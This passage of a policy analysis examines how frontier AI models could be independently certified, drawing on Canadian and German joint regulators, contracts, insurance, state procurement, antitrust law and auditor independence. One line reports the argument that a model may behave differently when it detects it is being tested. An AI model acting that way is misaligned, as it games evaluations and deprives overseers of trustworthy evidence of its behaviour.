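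Quebec, which had refused to join, asked its Court of Appeal whether the plan was constitutional. In 2017 a majority said it was not, partly because the council seemed to control what provincial legislatures could enact. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018). The court held that ministers could promise to propose a uniform law but could not bind their legislatures, which remained free to reject the council's changes or pass a different law. The provinces could delegate administrative power, including the power to write detailed rules, as long as they kept their authority to legislate.

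The 2018 decision would be a helpful precedent for an AI certifier in Canada. The provinces could delegate the testing of models sold to their residents, while Parliament dealt with catastrophic risks that no province could control. But the Court approved the plan largely because every legislature could still reject the joint policy, so the decision did not protect the authority against a province that later rejected the policy.

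The joint authority never opened. Quebec and Alberta, two of the four most populous provinces, stayed out, and the participating governments repeatedly missed their launch dates. In 2021, more than two years after winning the legal argument, those governments wound down the organization that was preparing the authority.

The provinces' older "passport" system is still in use. A company deals mainly with the regulator in its home province. When that regulator approves its prospectus, the document that describes an investment to the public, the approval takes effect in the other passport provinces under their own rules. Ontario, the largest market, never joined and makes its own decisions, but the other provinces accept its approvals. This system is much closer to recognition between US states than to a joint commission. It keeps 13 regulators, with the cost and variation that reformers wanted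 to remove, but no province had to close its own.

### The gambling authority in Halle

The German Länder can legislate on subjects that the constitution does not give to the federation. They can make treaties with one another on those subjects without a vote in the federal parliament. Their heads of government sign the treaty, and each Land's parliament approves it.

Germany's 16 Länder (states) are mainly responsible for regulating gambling, but online casinos serve customers in all of them at once. A 2012 treaty made Hesse responsible for licensing sports betting nationwide and let a committee of officials from all 16 Länder decide by a two-thirds majority what Hesse should do. In 2015 Hesse's highest administrative court concluded that this was probably unconstitutional, because the committee could make a Land's officials carry out a decision that that Land's voters could not control.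 A few weeks earlier, Bavaria's constitutional court had upheld the committee.

In a new treaty that took effect in July 2021, the German states (Länder) created a joint gambling authority with its own legal personality and staff. The authority is based in Halle, Saxony-Anhalt, and took over its full range of duties in 2023. It licenses online sports betting, virtual slot machines and poker nationwide, and acts against unlicensed operators. Every state has a representative on its administrative council. An operator that loses its licence can sue the authority in the administrative courts.

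The authority has only the powers the treaty gives it. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that the treaty did not let the authority order an internet access provider to block unlicensed gambling sites. To fill such a gap, the Länder have to negotiate an amendment and get it through their parliaments, which takes time. For an AI certifier, that delay would be a further reason to leave test methods out of the treaty.

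Another German body is closer to what a group of US states might want. The sixteen Länder jointly run the ZLG, an office in Bonn that approves and supervises notified bodies, the private certifiers that examine medical devices. The office has operated since the 1990s, which suggests that a joint body can last when its work is technical and each government would otherwise have to duplicate it.

The Länder could not copy either model for frontier AI today. The AI Act gives the Commission alone the power to supervise general-purpose AI models, and the federal parliament has wide power to regulate the economy. The Länder could make agreements about how their own schools or police use AI, within the limits of EU and federal law.

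### Legality and lasting consent

Canadian governments found a lawful design for a joint regulator but lost the political support needed to open it. Legal difficulties may have contributed to the failure. The first plan was unconstitutional, and the second spent years in court while governments changed and other priorities took over.

Germany's experience only partly supports the same view. A reform of the gambling treaty failed after a new government took office in Schleswig-Holstein in 2017 and refused to ratify the change. The later treaty succeeded, probably because the Länder had more to lose without one. Online operators were already reaching customers everywhere, and no Land could police them well alone.

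The EU is the weakest evidence for a general rule, because a member government that changes its mind about one EU law cannot withdraw from that law alone. Political support still affects what the EU enacts and how hard the Commission enforces it. Examples include the delay to the high-risk rules and the risk that formal action against OpenAI and Anthropic would anger President Trump.

American experience is closer to Canada's. New Jersey left the Waterfront Commission, and California and New York have long stayed out of the insurance compact. These are only a few cases, and they come from fields where the members already had their own working regulators. Having their own regulators was also a large part of why Quebec and Alberta could refuse to join. No US state yet has an agency that can test a frontier model, so states would have less to give up by sharing one now than after each had built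 its own.

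## Certification that binds through contracts, purchasing and insurance

A developer in San Francisco can grant a private certifier in Geneva rights over it by contract, and the developer's customers can insist that it do so. The payment card industry already runs a worldwide security scheme this way. Visa, Mastercard and other networks require the banks that process card payments to hold merchants to a common security standard, and the largest merchants undergo a yearly assessment. A merchant that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards.

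### The chain of contracts

The developer's contract with the certifier should list the models, records, computers and staff that an auditor may examine, because a general promise of cooperation invites disputes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because a model could do harm while the company is still using it internally, many risks depend on the company's own monitoring, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because the problem arose long before any release. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results, which would also give the contract a definite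 subject.

Publication is harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

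A developer could use such a clause to weaken a critical report by calling the evidence confidential. A better contract would define trade secrets in advance, give the developer a short period to request redactions, and send disputes to a neutral expert. The auditor should always be free to publish its conclusion and say what it could not check.

If the developer refuses access, a lawsuit may achieve little, because the certifier would struggle to prove a financial loss and courts rarely order a company to cooperate for months with someone it distrusts. Arbitration is more practical across borders, since more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign awards. The certifier's quickest remedy is to suspend the certificate and announce the reason. The harm to the developer depends on its other contracts.

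| Contract | Useful clause | Effect if the developer refuses access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and certifier | Access, publication and arbitration | The certifier suspends the certificate and announces why |
| Developer and business customer | The developer must keep its certificate valid | The customer can cancel |
| Developer and insurer | Cover or a lower premium depends on the certificate | The insurer can raise the price or decline to renew |
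| Developer and investor or lender | The developer must report the loss of its certificate | The investor can demand changes; the lender may be able to call in its loan |

Investors may have particular influence if the leading developers sell shares to the public, because a company that falsely described its certification in a prospectus could be liable to buyers of the shares.

These contracts can put heavy pressure on a developer to grant access, but only while its commercial partners enforce the terms. A hospital that depends on a model may overlook a suspended certificate, and monthly chatbot subscribers cannot negotiate terms. The developer can also let its contract with the certifier expire, and the certifier can order a model stopped only if the developer has agreed to that in advance.

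### What insurers can demand

Fire insurers supported William Merrill when he founded what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they wanted to know which electrical products would start fires. Marine insurers similarly expect a ship to have a certificate from a classification society, a private body that inspects hulls and engines around the world.

AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have had standard clauses for excluding harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Companies that lose this cover may buy separate AI insurance, and insurers can ask for an audit before selling it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, already links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard.

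Insurers have less reason to worry about catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $50 billion. The largest developers can also do without insurance, unless a statute or a major customer requires it. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses such as data leaks than to the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

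### California as a customer

California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 March, calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". It gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes". In them, vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The Governor then decides whether to use the recommendations, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

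These "certifications" would be suppliers' own declarations, since the order does not require an outside auditor. The three subjects the order names do not include catastrophic risk, though the list is not exhaustive. A vendor that misrepresents its safeguards may still be liable under laws against fraud in government contracting, according to Ropes & Gray. The order does not tell agencies to review existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

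A state has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Under the market-participant rule, the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict a state's choice of trading partners. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the US Supreme Court let Boston require that city residents make up at least half the workforce on projects it paid for. California could require its own offices to use certified models. It could probably also prefer local auditors, which it could not do in a rule for the whole market.

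That freedom ends where a state uses a purchase or sale to control conduct outside that transaction. In *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984), Alaska sold timber on condition that the buyer process it in Alaska. Four justices concluded that the state was regulating a market it did not take part in. California would have a similar problem if it bought only from developers that certified every model they sold, including those sold to other customers.

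The market-participant rule also does not always protect states from preemption. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on state purchases from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because Wisconsin was adding its own punishment to a federal scheme. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement for a clean-up project, because the agency was acting like a private owner who wanted the work finished on time. Requiring a certificate for the model that runs a state's benefits system is closer to *Boston Harbor*. Executive Order N-5-26 also asks for ways to exclude contractors found by courts to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such exclusions look more like *Gould* wherever federal law already sets the penalty.

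Ropes & Gray note that the White House's March proposal for preempting state AI laws would exempt "state government procurement and use of AI". If Congress kept that exemption, states might still be able to require certification for the AI they buy, even if the federal statute displaced compulsory state audits.

States can buy together without a compact. Through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative run by state procurement officials, one state holds a competition among suppliers and other states sign up to the resulting terms. GovRAMP, a non-profit formerly called StateRAMP, comes closer to certification. Outside assessors check cloud services against GovRAMP's security standard, and participating governments can rely on the results when they buy. An AI version could start with a shared contract clause that requires a current certificate and lets each state cancel if the certifier suspends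 the certificate. Each state would sign its own contract and could leave, so the arrangement probably would not need congressional consent.

States might still be too small a customer to influence a developer. Even the Pentagon could not be sure of getting its way with Anthropic. Akin Gump reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after a procurement dispute, and that a federal judge blocked the designation. States would have more influence if hospitals, universities and local governments used the same clause.

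### The text of the White House accord

Six technology companies have promised outside audits, though no buyer required them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

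The accord describes four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. In the outside assessment, companies would work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the companies decide what their controls are intended to do, a developer could pass with weak controls that worked as designed.

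The accord leaves out most of what would make an audit credible. According to National Law Review, it does not address auditors' qualifications, standards of independence, test methods, reporting rules or publication. The accord also names no supervising agency and sets no penalties.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use the firmer "will" only for meetings on standards and best practices. That reading is slightly too harsh, because the pact also states near the end that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

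### A broken promise as deception

That sentence matters because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and has often done so against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. The FTC generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could punish signatories of the accord in the same way.

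A case based on the White House accord alone would probably be weak, because its main terms are vague and few people consult it before choosing a chatbot. A specific claim in the company's own marketing would be much easier to challenge. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards, when the auditor had seen only a summary, the FTC could check the claim against the facts. For a first violation, the FTC would usually get an order to stop, with fines only if the company broke the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest way to recover consumers' money.

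State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer-protection laws, and several could sue together. California's law has a wide reach. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, which the state may penalize if it is false or misleading. A developer's public statements about its audits could well qualify as commercial speech too. But none of these laws requires a company to make promises about audits, so lawyers may respond by making the promises vaguer.

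### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have made a commitment more demanding than those in the accord. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic began giving a team from the non-profit METR this access in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The company says evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

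A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is an awkward choice for Anthropic by that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to keep its partner happy.

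OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. A company can narrow a voluntary commitment in this way without breaking any contract. A customer that wants employee-level access to continue should therefore require it in its contract with the developer.

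### When competitors may require a certificate

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A cloud company may choose on its own to rent computers only to certified developers. But if the three largest cloud companies agreed to do so, a developer they excluded could sue.

The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), in which a trade association that included gas companies and rival manufacturers refused a ceramic gas burner its seal of approval. The gas companies then would not supply gas for it. The manufacturer claimed that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors had influenced them, and the Supreme Court let its antitrust suit proceed. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code.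 The Court held that governments' frequent adoption of the code did not give the producers antitrust immunity.

The law usually allows competitors to agree on a safety standard if the criteria are technical, outsiders can take part and rejected applicants can appeal. Courts then weigh the standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A 2004 statute extends that approach to standards organizations, including when they test products for conformity. If they notify the government, it also limits the damages they face. The companies that take part do not get the same protection.

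A good motive does not make an agreement to stop competing lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition. Courts would reject the same defence from developers that agreed to delay their models until all of them had certificates. The President's signature on the accord would not protect them, since the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval by federal officials does not excuse price-fixing.

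Insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust law for business that the states regulate, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. The Supreme Court explained in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993) that insurers who jointly insist on certain policy terms are not necessarily engaged in a boycott, but they are if they refuse a customer unrelated business to force it to accept those terms. Where state law regulates AI policies, insurers might therefore be able to agree to require a certificate for AI coverage, but they could not jointly refuse to sell a developer fire insurance until it was certified.

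### State supervision and industry members

States can protect a certification scheme from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin grower challenged a California programme that restricted sales to keep prices up. The Supreme Court upheld the programme because the Sherman Act was not meant to restrain a state acting as a government. Private parties can share this immunity if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises how they carry it out.

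A public body may need supervision too. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth whitening by non-dentists, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the board had no antitrust immunity, because active participants in the market controlled it and no other state official had reviewed its decision to act.

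California, New York and Illinois might create a nine-member board to certify frontier models and give five seats to developers' employees. Under *North Carolina Dental*, the board would need state supervision to have antitrust immunity if it refused a certificate to a new competitor. Giving those seats to audit firms instead would cause a similar problem whenever the board decided which rival auditors to approve. The Court did not define the "controlling number" of market participants that triggers the supervision requirement, so even four industry members might be too many if the others routinely deferred to them.

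The simplest solution is to give industry experts an advisory role and no vote. If the states wanted them to vote, each legislature would have to authorize the restriction on competition. An official with no stake in the market would also have to review the substance of each important decision and have the power to veto or change it. A joint board would be safest with such an official in every member state, because one state's supervision might not count as another's. These reviews would take time, but they would also help the board meet state rules on delegating power to private parties.

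### Auditors the client chooses and pays

Evaluators started work inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, while Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until 2028. By then, voluntary work could have trained auditors and shown which kinds of access reveal problems. The Cato Institute also values companies' freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor, because licensing could slow the field while methods are changing quickly. This is a good argument for starting now, though there are few evaluators at present and several developers list the same organizations.

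Speed does not make unwilling companies take part. Just Security criticizes the federal government's voluntary review of new models because it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Buyers and insurers can pressure some of those companies, but they have little influence over a developer that gives its model away or uses it only internally.

Companies that do take part may also get weaker audits if they pay the auditor themselves. Esther Duflo and three other economists found good evidence of this in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory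 met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than a model's hidden abilities, so an AI auditor may have even more room to interpret uncertain results in the client's favour.

Contracts can reproduce most of the Gujarat reforms without state assignment of auditors, which California is considering. Developers, insurers and large customers could pay into a fund run by an independent certifier. The certifier would choose each developer's auditor, set the fee in advance and have a second team recheck a sample of the results. Developers would probably resist giving up the choice of who sees their secrets. The certifier could let them object to an auditor over a stated conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement.
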